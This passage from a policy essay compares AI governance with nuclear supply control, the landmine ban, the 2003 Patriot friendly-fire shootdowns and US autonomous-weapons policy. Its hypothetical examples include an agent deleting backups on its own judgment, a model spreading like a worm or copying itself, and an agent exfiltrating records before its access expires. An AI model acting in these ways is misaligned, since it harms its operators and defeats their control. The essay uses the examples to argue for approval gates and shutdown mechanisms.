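She sorts the resulting 43 studies into four problem areas. The first is the early governance of a new technology, where studies often discuss the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. One study concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that rivals would reject AI rules that did the same. The second is international security, where studies borrow ideas such as deterrence. The third is international institutions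 and agreements, where studies often use the IAEA as a model and often criticize it. The fourth is domestic safety regulation, including the principle that a developer must show that its risks are below a set level before going ahead.

Hatz also lists the differences that researchers and critics see between AI and nuclear technology. AI is general-purpose software that is hard to monitor and is changing quickly and unpredictably. Private companies lead its development, and governments do not agree about its dangers as they did about those of the atomic bomb after Hiroshima. Her lists do not include AI's ability to act by itself.

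This may be partly because she excluded works arguing that existing agreements or law should expand to cover specific applications such as AI-enabled weapons. One of the studies, by Sastry and colleagues, does warn that a future model might pursue goals nobody intended and spread through networks like a computer worm. But they give this as a reason to regulate training and do not list it among the limits of their comparison with uranium.

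Her main finding is that the analogy has uses other than copying nuclear institutions. It supplies concepts for describing rivalry between states, helps identify approaches that are likely to fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss because governments once considered equally ambitious ones. This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history. It doesn't help much in deciding whether an IAEA for AI would work, since a comparison can be valuable by this standard even if it shows that the institution would fail.

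### The critics' case

Afina and Lewis object that AI is a general-purpose technology, as does AI Frontiers. The most important application of splitting the atom is a weapon, whereas most uses of AI are likely to be commercial, so controls on AI could obstruct much harmless activity. Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing and monitor only the largest users. This answers the worry about ordinary businesses fairly well, but they acknowledge that a small specialised model could also be dangerous. AI Frontiers adds that slightly older models may be good enough for most criminal and military purposes, in which case guarding the most advanced chips would achieve less.

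The critics also point out that software can be copied, which is why supporters of chip controls focus on hardware. AI Frontiers replies that hardware is hard to control too. It cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China, expects Chinese firms to catch up in making their own, and adds that better algorithms reduce the number of chips a given model needs. Sastry and colleagues accept much of this and suggest that chip controls may affect when others obtain a capability but not whether they do. AI Frontiers likewise thinks that export controls slow others down. The two sides are closer than the headline of the AI Frontiers article implies, and they disagree mainly about whether the delay justifies the controls.

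The last objection is that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI. Fujimoto and Benz take this point from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison and add that companies may give too little weight to national interests. But nuclear inspectors have dealt with private industry for decades. Baker describes how states require nuclear plant operators to keep accounts of their nuclear material, and how the nuclear powers offered their own commercial plants for inspection to reassure countries that feared a competitive disadvantage. This objection therefore seems the easiest to answer, at least while only a few companies can train the most advanced models.

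Afina and Lewis prefer something closer to the US Food and Drug Administration, with audits, risk assessments and staged releases. AI Frontiers favours standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Unlike the non-proliferation system, both approaches mostly deal with how products behave when used by people who are allowed to have them.

### What supply control leaves out

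Supply control limits who has a technology, but it does not govern what a lawful holder's system does while it is running. This gap matters less for nuclear material, because people must build plutonium into a bomb and choose its target.

An AI company could comply with every rule on chips and still lose control of an agent. Suppose it has declared all its hardware, reported its training run and passed its inspections. It then tells an agent to reduce the cost of its computer systems, and the agent deletes backups that it wrongly classifies as unnecessary. A pre-set limit on deleting files, or a person who had to approve the deletion, might have prevented the loss. Sastry and colleagues warn that risks from a model used only inside its developer's company may even be more severe, because the model could have easier access to private code and its own files.

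Supply control still helps indirectly with autonomous systems. If only a few dozen organisations can train the most advanced models, a regulator can examine each one closely and impose conditions on training. Another of Baker's sample rules would require large models for autonomous weapons to undergo training that reduces unintended behaviour. That would affect what a system does long after the inspection.

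Chips also limit how many copies of a system can run at once. If one copy of a model needs eight chips to run at full speed, a company with 8,000 chips can run a thousand copies at that speed. An agent that began copying itself would run short of hardware, as the Slammer worm ran short of network capacity, unless it could break into other people's computers. The owner of the chips can also cut their power or network connection, so controlling the supply of chips gives some ability to stop a running system. But a single copy using very few chips may do a lot of damage before the owner shuts it down.

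### When the weights are public

A model's weights are the numbers set during training that largely determine its behaviour. They are stored in files that a developer can publish for anyone to download. Many advanced models are at least partly open in this way, according to AI Frontiers.

Publishing a model's weights ends supply control over that model because it gives people the finished product. Published information about bomb design has often not been enough to give a country a bomb, since the country would still lack the plutonium or uranium. Sastry and colleagues find no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of weights, which lets a person with moderate skill in machine learning skip the expensive training and need only enough hardware to run the model. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) also contrasts rare nuclear materials with models that spread cheaply after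 release. Limits on chips can still make it hard to run thousands of copies, but they can't keep the model from someone who wants to run one. Theft can have the same result, so Sastry and colleagues also call for strong cybersecurity.

A developer also cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, because the copies are on machines it does not control. While the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, customers use the model over the internet, and the developer can correct, restrict or withdraw it for everyone. After publication, the developer can release a safer version, but nobody has to install it, and a person who wants the dangerous behaviour has a reason not to. A government could order websites to remove the files, but this would not delete copies people already had.

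The IAEA may end its safeguards on nuclear material once a state has used the material up, diluted it until it is unusable, or made it impractical to recover. Using an AI model, however, does not use up its weights, and anyone who has kept a copy can publish it again.

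## Landmines: the ban on weapons that their victims set off

A landmine is also hard to recall once a soldier has laid it. A sensor sets it off, usually a simple one such as a pressure plate or a tripwire. It reacts the same way to a soldier or a farmer, during the war or thirty years later. Governments have tried both a complete ban and rules that allow some mines if they are fenced in or stop working after a fixed time.

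### The definition and the Claymore

The complete ban is the Mine Ban Treaty, which 122 countries signed in Ottawa in December 1997. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), the treaty's supporters negotiated it outside the usual UN talks because those required every state to agree, and the heaviest users of mines would not. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land, though members can vote to extend the clearance deadline. In the final talks, the United States asked for an exception for Korea and a definition that would have spared some of its anti-tank weapons. The Arms Control Association reports that the states in favour of a ban overwhelmingly rejected US attempts to amend the draft.

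The *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, as published by the UN Mine Action Service (UNMAS), bans mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". This includes mines set off by pressure plates, tripwires, or sensors that react to heat or movement. The definition has no exception for accurate sensors. Members could not use even a mine that exploded only when it detected an enemy uniform, because a person's presence would still set it off.

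The ban doesn't cover mines that only vehicles set off, even if they carry a device that explodes when someone tampers with them. No person decides when these mines explode either, so the treaty is not a general ban on weapons that act by themselves.

The ban applies to a Claymore only when the victim sets it off. The Claymore is an American weapon that stands on short legs above the ground and throws about 700 steel balls in one direction. If a soldier connects one to a hand-held firing device, watches a path, and squeezes the handle when an enemy patrol appears, the weapon is operator-dependent, like a rifle, and the ban does not apply. If the soldier instead runs a tripwire across the path and leaves, the next person to catch the wire fires the weapon, which makes it an anti-personnel mine, even though the explosive, the steel balls and the injuries are the same.

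The word "designed" creates a small difficulty, because a government could argue that a Claymore built for command firing remains legal whatever a soldier later attaches to it. Canada's *Anti-Personnel Mines Convention Implementation Act* avoids this by covering any mine "designed, altered or intended" to be set off by its victim. That wording covers a Claymore fitted with a tripwire, but an inspector who finds a Claymore in a warehouse still can't tell how soldiers will use it.

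### Mines that expire

Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons allows anti-personnel mines within set limits. States also discuss autonomous weapons under this convention. A July 2025 copy of the UN Treaty Collection's *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* lists 106 parties to the protocol.

UNMAS's *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996) requires an army that lays long-lasting mines by hand to mark the edge of the area, keep civilians out with a fence or other barrier, and have soldiers monitor the area. The army must also clear the mines before it abandons the area, unless it hands the area to another state's forces that accept these duties. If an enemy attack drives the army out, it need not comply until it regains the ground. The protection is therefore weakest where a front is moving, and civilians may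 return to such places before anyone has found the mines.

An army does not have to fence off its mines if they stop working by themselves. Anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance must always be of this kind. Each mine must have a self-destruction mechanism, which blows it up after a set time, and a backup self-deactivation mechanism, which stops it working once an essential component, such as a battery, has irreversibly run out.

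The permitted failure rates are in the protocol's technical annex. A Polish explanatory memorandum on the legal site Inforlex summarises them: at least 90% of the mines must self-destruct within 30 days, and at most one in a thousand may still be active after 120 days. For an army that lays 10,000 mines, this works out as follows:

- On the first day, all 10,000 may be active.
- After 30 days, up to 10%, or 1,000 mines, may have failed to self-destruct.
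- After 120 days, up to 0.1%, or 10 mines, may still be active.

If 1,000 mines fail to self-destruct, the backup has to disable at least 990 of them. The disabled mines still contain explosive, and a clearance team that finds a mine can't safely assume it has been disabled.

Ten active mines is a great improvement on 10,000, and the limit holds even if the army has lost its maps. But expiry doesn't protect a child who crosses the field on the fifth day, and a million mines that only just met the standard could leave a thousand active after four months. The standard also applies to how manufacturers design the mines, which could perform worse after weeks in mud or frost.

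The Mine Ban Treaty prohibits using a Claymore with a tripwire, but the protocol allows it under some conditions. Soldiers may use one for up to 72 hours without a marked and fenced perimeter, provided that it is right beside their unit and they watch the area to keep civilians out. This exception covers weapons that sit on or above the ground and throw fragments in an arc of less than 90 degrees, as the Claymore does.

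### What the ban has achieved

The treaty now binds 162 countries, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which summarises the latest *Landmine Monitor*, the annual report of the campaign for the ban. Of these, 157 report that they have no stockpile. Ninety-four countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, a total of more than 55 million mines. Thirty-two members have cleared every minefield they knew of, most recently Croatia in March 2026.

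Clearing the rest is slow. Landmine Monitor (2025) reports that in 2024 members declared about 1,115 square kilometres safe and destroyed at least 105,640 mines, or roughly one mine per hectare. About 80% of that land was declared safe through "non-technical survey", which mostly means checking records and asking local people, without searching the ground, so much of the work is finding out where there are no mines. Of the 32 members that still had a clearance deadline, 26 had been working towards it for at least 20 years.

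Mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025. At least 84% were civilians, and half of the civilians whose age was known were children. The annual total had fallen from 7,093 in 2020 to about 4,700 in 2022 before it rose again, according to The Insider's *Число жертв мин достигло максимума в мире за пять лет* (2026), a Russian-language news report. Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the mine ban treaty, accounted for half of the 2025 total. Improvised mines that victims set off caused 1,530 casualties, more than any other type of device, according to Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says* (2026). Many of these mines are made by armed groups, which can't join a treaty between states.

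The treaty deserves most of the credit for the destroyed stockpiles. Members had a legal deadline for destroying their mines, and armies rarely destroy usable weapons without one. Some governments, though, were probably giving up mines they no longer wanted.

The treaty's effect on casualties is much less certain. MAG's *Mine Ban Convention*, a page by a mine-clearance charity, credits the treaty with reducing casualties from 25,000 a year to fewer than 1,000 in 2012, a fall of 95%. The lower number seems plausible only if it leaves out improvised mines and other explosives, in which case the two figures may not count the same things. The claim also credits the treaty with any drop in casualties that came from wars ending in those years. The ban very likely saved many lives, since the 55 million mines destroyed can no longer injure anyone, but there is no good way to express that effect as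 a percentage.

Global Rift argues that the treaty also made mines shameful, so that even major powers outside it largely avoided using them for years. This is possible but hard to prove. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty. In late 2024, it announced two transfers to Ukraine. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that the investigative group Bellingcat found signs in satellite images that American forces dropped mines in Iran this year. The White House refused to comment. Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022.

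### Five members leave

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended leaving the treaty, and Finland also decided to leave. The Baltic withdrawals, the first by any country, took effect in December 2025. Finland's followed on 10 January 2026, as UNN's *Finland officially withdrew from the Ottawa Convention* (2026) reported, and Poland's on 20 February.

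All five gave the threat from Russia as their reason. TRT World's *Poland, Baltics signal intent to withdraw from landmines treaty* quotes the speaker of Lithuania's parliament, Saulius Skvernelis, who pointed to his country's long border with unfriendly states and to an enemy that "is not bound by any conventions". Ukraine's foreign ministry similarly says that Russia's mass use of mines gave it an "asymmetric advantage" over Ukraine, which had promised not to use them.

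The five countries' plans vary widely. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million anti-personnel mines from domestic manufacturers, and Finland plans to begin producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Estonia's defence minister said in 2025 that the country had no plans to use such mines, so Estonia seems to have left the treaty mainly to keep the option open.

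Ukraine could not leave in the same way because, under the treaty, a state at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the war is over. In July 2025, Ukraine announced that it would "suspend" the treaty instead. Human Rights Watch considers this unlawful and reports that Ukraine has since produced and used new mines, including types that drones deliver. The rule on withdrawal was meant to stop members from abandoning the ban when they are most tempted to use mines. But it also gives countries that fear invasion a reason to leave early, since they may not be able to leave later.

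Humanitarian organisations condemned the withdrawals. When the first four countries announced their plans, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines warned that leaving would endanger their own populations and send the wrong signal. Mark Hiznay, an editor of the *Monitor*, said in its 2025 press release that clearing the land of mines could take decades and enormous resources. The campaign's director, Tamar Gabelnick, told reporters that the war in Ukraine revolves around drones, and asked how a mine could protect anyone from a drone attack.

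Hiznay's argument is more persuasive. Mines don't stop drones, but armies lay them to slow soldiers and vehicles. Ukraine has more experience of drone warfare than almost any other country, and it still chose to make mines in breach of its promise. That is evidence against the idea that mines are obsolete, though it doesn't prove that they work well. The long-term harm to civilians is much better documented, and much of it would fall on the people the mines were supposed to defend.

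The ban is still formally in force. Three countries joined while the five were leaving, and one of them, Lebanon, joined during a conflict, which Gabelnick cites as proof that a country under attack need not choose mines. But many other members are unlikely to be invaded, so they give up little by promising not to use mines. The withdrawals suggest that a ban is much weaker for a country that expects to fight a neighbour outside the treaty. The treaty has few ways to keep such a country to its promise. It provides for requests for clarification and fact-finding missions, but Greece has been in breach of its stockpile-destruction deadline since 2008.

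Past compliance still has some effect on a country that leaves the treaty. Finland can now legally have mines, but it will take until 2028 to begin making them. That delay could matter in a crisis, though Ukraine's 3D-printed mines suggest that a country at war can make simple ones much sooner.

The five countries are also parties to Amended Protocol II, so its rules on fences and expiry still apply to them after they leave the ban. Russia is a party to the protocol too. If Poland laid all 15 million mines and they met the expiry standard, up to 15,000 could still be active after 120 days.

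### Triggers and expiry times for cleverer systems

A rule about who triggers a weapon can apply to machines far more complex than a mine, because nobody has to measure how intelligent or accurate the machine is. If a drone can attack either on a person's command or by itself when its camera detects someone, a law modelled on the mine ban would allow only the first use. Compliance would be harder to check than with mines, because a software setting isn't visible the way a tripwire is. The rule also covers only who gives the command. The soldier with the Claymore is watching the path, whereas a drone operator may approve a target on a screen without understanding why the computer chose it.

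Expiry times are easier to apply to software. A company could give an AI agent a password for its customer database that stops working at six in the evening unless an employee renews it. Like a mine's battery, the password runs out even if everyone forgets about it. A shutdown command is more like a mine's self-destruct mechanism, because it has to work when it is needed. The protocol requires mines to have both mechanisms in case self-destruction fails, and the same precaution makes sense for software.

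Failure rates are less useful for software than for mines. A manufacturer can test a sample of mines and estimate how many of the rest will fail, because most faults affect one mine or one batch. All copies of a program share the same faults, so a situation that stops the time limit from working in one copy could stop it in all of them.

A mine stays in place and can do only one thing, so its owner knows the worst it can do before laying it, and a fence, a map and an expiry date guard against most of the danger. An AI agent can act on any computer its connections and permissions let it reach, and it can choose among many actions. If it had a password that gave it access to a customer database for an hour, it could copy the records elsewhere in the first minute, and the copy would remain after the password expired.

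## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

Unlike a minefield, an air-defence battery has a crew who can watch it work and stop it. Even so, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his plane.

### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery's radar scans the sky, and its computer builds a track for each object, a running record of its position and movement. The computer classifies the track, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars like the battery's own. The classification depends on the object's flight path and on "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a system in which the battery sends a radio signal and equipment on a friendly aircraft answers automatically. The crew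 see this classification as a symbol on a screen. They are supposed to add what they know from headquarters and other units, apply the rules of engagement and decide whether to fire.

Patriot has no fully manual mode. In semi-automatic mode, a human is in the loop and must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system can launch without that authorisation, and the crew are on the loop, able to halt an engagement or abort an interceptor in flight.

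John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains that engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. The Army introduced it in 1984 with guidance that crews should not use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for operators to handle each step. Afterwards the Army continued to rely on automatic mode, while training its crews less and staffing them with less experienced people.

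In 2003 the batteries' task was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence.

### The British Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew sent an IFF signal, got no answer, and fired; they had about one minute to decide. Both men on board the Tornado died instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main, the pilot, and David Williams, the navigator.

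The crew could check very little, according to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British board of inquiry. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could send encrypted IFF signals but lacked the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the aircraft around it. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters.

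The board found eight contributory factors. One was that the computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in use around the world, instead of only those Iraq was known to have. The criteria were so broad that a plane coming in to land could meet them. Another factor was training, which taught crews to fire early and trust the system, and spent little time on false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), from the US military's news service DVIDS, reports that an American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

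*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes this crew as failing to override an automated system, and Hawley also blames reliance on automatic mode. But according to the British summary, the crew launched the missile. If so, a person approved the shot, and a rule requiring that approval would not have saved the Tornado.

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

On 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook it for an Iraqi air-defence radar and fired a HARM anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody. An American official quoted in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003) said the crew was unhurt because the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery.

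It is unclear what the battery's crew saw or how long they had. The Washington Post, quoted in *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces Again* (2003), reported that the Patriot had "prepared to fire". StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claimed, without giving a source, that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortars and left the equipment on automatic, which would mean that nobody was supervising it. In an account reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Robert Riggs, a television reporter who was with the battery, recalled that everyone mistook the F-16's missile for a mortar attack. That mistake may be how the story about mortars started. The pilot had complete control over whether to fire, and he still attacked his own side after a warning that a radar was tracking him.

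After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, the officer coordinating several batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.

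Near the end of its flight, the interceptor used its own seeker to look for the missile but found an American F/A-18. The interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, aged 30, who was flying back to his aircraft carrier.

Hawley does not say how many seconds the crews had, and he doubts that they ever knew they were firing at an aircraft. They had some reason to doubt the screen, since Riggs described operators wondering whether the missiles it showed were real. An Army inquiry judged that there was enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley calls this hindsight and says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. But US Central Command's summary of its own investigation found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. *Investigation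 Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that the summary took more than 20 months to appear.

Standby was an authorisation control, and it failed because returning a launcher to ready also authorised it to fire. If readiness and authorisation had had separate controls, the tactical director could have prepared the launchers without allowing them to fire.

### Why the crews could not supervise the system

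The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, identified three shortfalls in Patriot's performance:

- Encrypted IFF worked very poorly. Exercises had already revealed this, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.
- Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and warships did not share a common picture of the sky, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- The largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks but not this war, in which Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

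The board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft and more control for operators. Its figures also illustrate how a very accurate computer can still produce mostly false alarms. If, hypothetically, the computer had mistaken one in a thousand of the war's 41,000 friendly flights for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms and nine real ones. An operator who believed them all would have been wrong about four times in five. Even a much lower error rate matters with so many flights. Patriots actually engaged eleven targets, two of which were friendly aircraft.

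After the war, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". According to Hawley, people are very bad at this. When a system nearly always works, its operators stop making checks and lose track of what is happening around them. If something odd then appears, they have to work out the situation before they can judge whether to intervene. Their skills also fade, because the machine does the work that would have kept them in practice.

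Hawley thinks automation increases the need for expertise, because a supervisor has to know how the system reaches its results and where it tends to go wrong. The Army assumed automation would reduce that need. It gave Patriot crews short training, rewarded them for completing drills by rote, and moved people to other jobs before they became really proficient. In his view, a system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, whatever its official mode.

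Hawley had warned the Army about all this in 1992, so he had some stake in being right. But the British board and the Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained crews to trust the system. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) examines earlier causes, using the shootdowns as one of four cases to show how flaws in buying and developing software contribute to military accidents. Hawley partly agrees. He says the Pentagon locks in its requirements early and leaves most testing until the design is nearly finished, when it is hard to change how people and machine work together.

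The Army has since taught crews to question the computer's classifications and has added incidents like those of 2003 to their training. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make people doubt it. Experiments give a better idea of how often this happens than two shootdowns can, though the tasks in them are simpler.

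*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their features and practised five times. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, a supposed AI or human analyst then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their own. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested.

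Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. They estimated that people with the least background switched after AI advice 20% of the time, those with a moderate background 25%, and those with the most 16%. They explain this pattern by saying that people who learn a little about AI become overconfident about it, then come to understand its limits as they learn more.

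That is plausible, but the differences are fairly small, and people with more AI background may differ in other ways too. Switching was also not always a mistake, because the advice was often right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to listen to anyone who might know more.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier study who had also attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all trials and the comparison group in 9.0%, including trials where the AI was right in the total. In trials where the AI was wrong,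 the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the comparison group.

Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still being tested, while the comparison group switched about equally often for both. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the results. The cadets started out better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with 52% for the public, but the gap in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background. They could not adjust for the three years between the two surveys, during which chatbots became common.

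Kahn and colleagues counted about 45% of trials in each group as rejecting correct AI advice, which they call algorithm aversion. That figure probably exaggerates how much people distrusted the AI. The number of trials matches what we would expect if they had counted every easy round with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, so there was nothing to change.

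Neither experiment reproduces General Vane's problem. The cadets typically spent 12 minutes on the survey, with a new aircraft every few seconds, and the advice was wrong about half the time. A Patriot crew may watch a screen for weeks and see very few serious errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. A real crew could therefore make these errors at considerably higher rates than the cadets did.

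Teaching crews to distrust the machine would not solve the problem. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### When a supervisor can change the outcome

A person on the loop can prevent a wrong shot only if they have information from outside the system, enough time to use it, practice handling the system's mistakes, and authority to refuse.

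The Tornado's crew died largely because the battery lacked independent information. The missing IFF reply must have seemed to confirm that the track was hostile, but the computer had already used it to classify the track. A working link to headquarters would have given the battery's crew a second, independent source. On 2 April two batteries mistook the F/A-18 for a missile. Their agreement may also have looked like confirmation, but batteries running similar software can make the same mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that designs reduce automation bias best when they make people verify the output themselves.

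The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute, enough time to press a button but probably not to get help through a relay. Waiting would have given them more information, because the plane's path was about to change, but it could have killed them if the plane had really been a missile. The tactical director had less chance to correct his mistake on 2 April. Once a launcher was ready, it fired the interceptor without a further order, and he could only try to abort it in flight.

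The crews lacked practice in both cases. The first crew had trained on generic threats, and in the other case the tactical director either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. Rehearsing that exact sequence would probably have helped him more than a general warning about automation.

The authority to refuse was the only condition that both cases met, at least on paper. The rules allowed the first crew to fire but do not seem to have required it, and the tactical director could have ended the engagement. But the power to refuse has little value when people are trained not to use it. American rules on such systems called for "positive human control", which in Hawley's experience could mean little more than having someone sit at the controls.

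### Missiles that arrive within seconds

Requiring a crew to approve each shot can also kill people, because the crew may be too late to stop a ballistic missile from landing on a crowded camp. Despite his criticism, Hawley thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary when many missiles arrive at once, because operators who insist on checking each one could be overwhelmed.

Patriot's record against missiles in 2003 partly supports this argument. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriots did not fire at another six missiles because of where they were likely to land. If a delay for approval had let one of the nine hit a barracks, that missile could have killed more than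 the three people who died in the shootdowns.

But the board's public summary doesn't compare automatic with semi-automatic operation, so we can't tell from it how many of the nine missiles a crew would have missed if it had to approve each shot. The board also notes that the Iraqi missiles were relatively slow, although their short range made them harder to stop.

After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved the particular shot. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because there is often too little time to get approval when a ballistic missile is coming. The restriction caused no deaths because no more ballistic missiles came, so the absence of deaths is not evidence that such a restriction is safe.

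The need for speed is a much weaker reason to fire automatically at the Tornado than at a ballistic missile. The Patriot crew had a minute to decide, and the plane was in a part of the sky full of friendly aircraft. A battery could fire automatically at ballistic missiles but need a person's approval to fire at any track that might be an aircraft. This would not have saved White, since the false track looked like a ballistic missile. Another pre-set limit might have saved him, such as allowing automatic fire only when a different type of sensor had also detected the missile, though waiting for that sensor would sometimes let a real missile through.

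Commanders could also reserve automatic fire for heavy attacks. Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all or nothing, giving operators few chances to influence an engagement. Nine missiles in 30 days was a much lighter attack than the kind for which Hawley considers near-autonomous operation necessary, and for most of that month nearly everything on the radar was friendly.

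## United States policy on autonomous weapons

In November 2012, the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. It revised the directive in January 2023. The directive does not require a person to control every attack, though news reports often say it does.

### What the directive requires

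The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that a person supervises and can override, known as having a human on the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, though it may track them, time the shot and home in by itself. The 2012 definition, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, used thephrase "human operator". The 2023 version drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the change seems to make no difference.

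US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". In an August 2018 paper, the US government called the term flexible because no single level suits every weapon and situation. A commander can meet the requirement by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon, without approving each attack.

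Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research at the development stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the fielding stage. They check that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will stop or ask the operator for instructions if it cannot. They also check that its design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need.

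Some weapons don't need the senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no autonomous mode. Supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships against equipment such as incoming missiles are also exempt, as are autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by jamming a radar. A new air-defence system like Patriot that fires automatically at missiles would therefore probably be exempt.

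The directive doesn't apply to mines, unarmed vehicles, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or cyber weapons. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the 2023 revision, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already covered cyber systems. An AI agent that broke into enemy computers would be outside the directive, however independently it acted. A separate program that recommends targets to a person would probably be outside it too, because it isn't a weapon.

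The testing duties are much more specific than the phrase about human judgement, and they also apply to weapons that are exempt from the senior review. The armed forces must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, look for behaviour that nobody anticipated, and test again after changing the software. The controls must clearly show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. Such a display might have reminded the Patriot tactical director on 2 April 2003 that his batteries were in automatic mode. But the directive requires only that unintended attacks fall to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so officials also have to decide what is acceptable.

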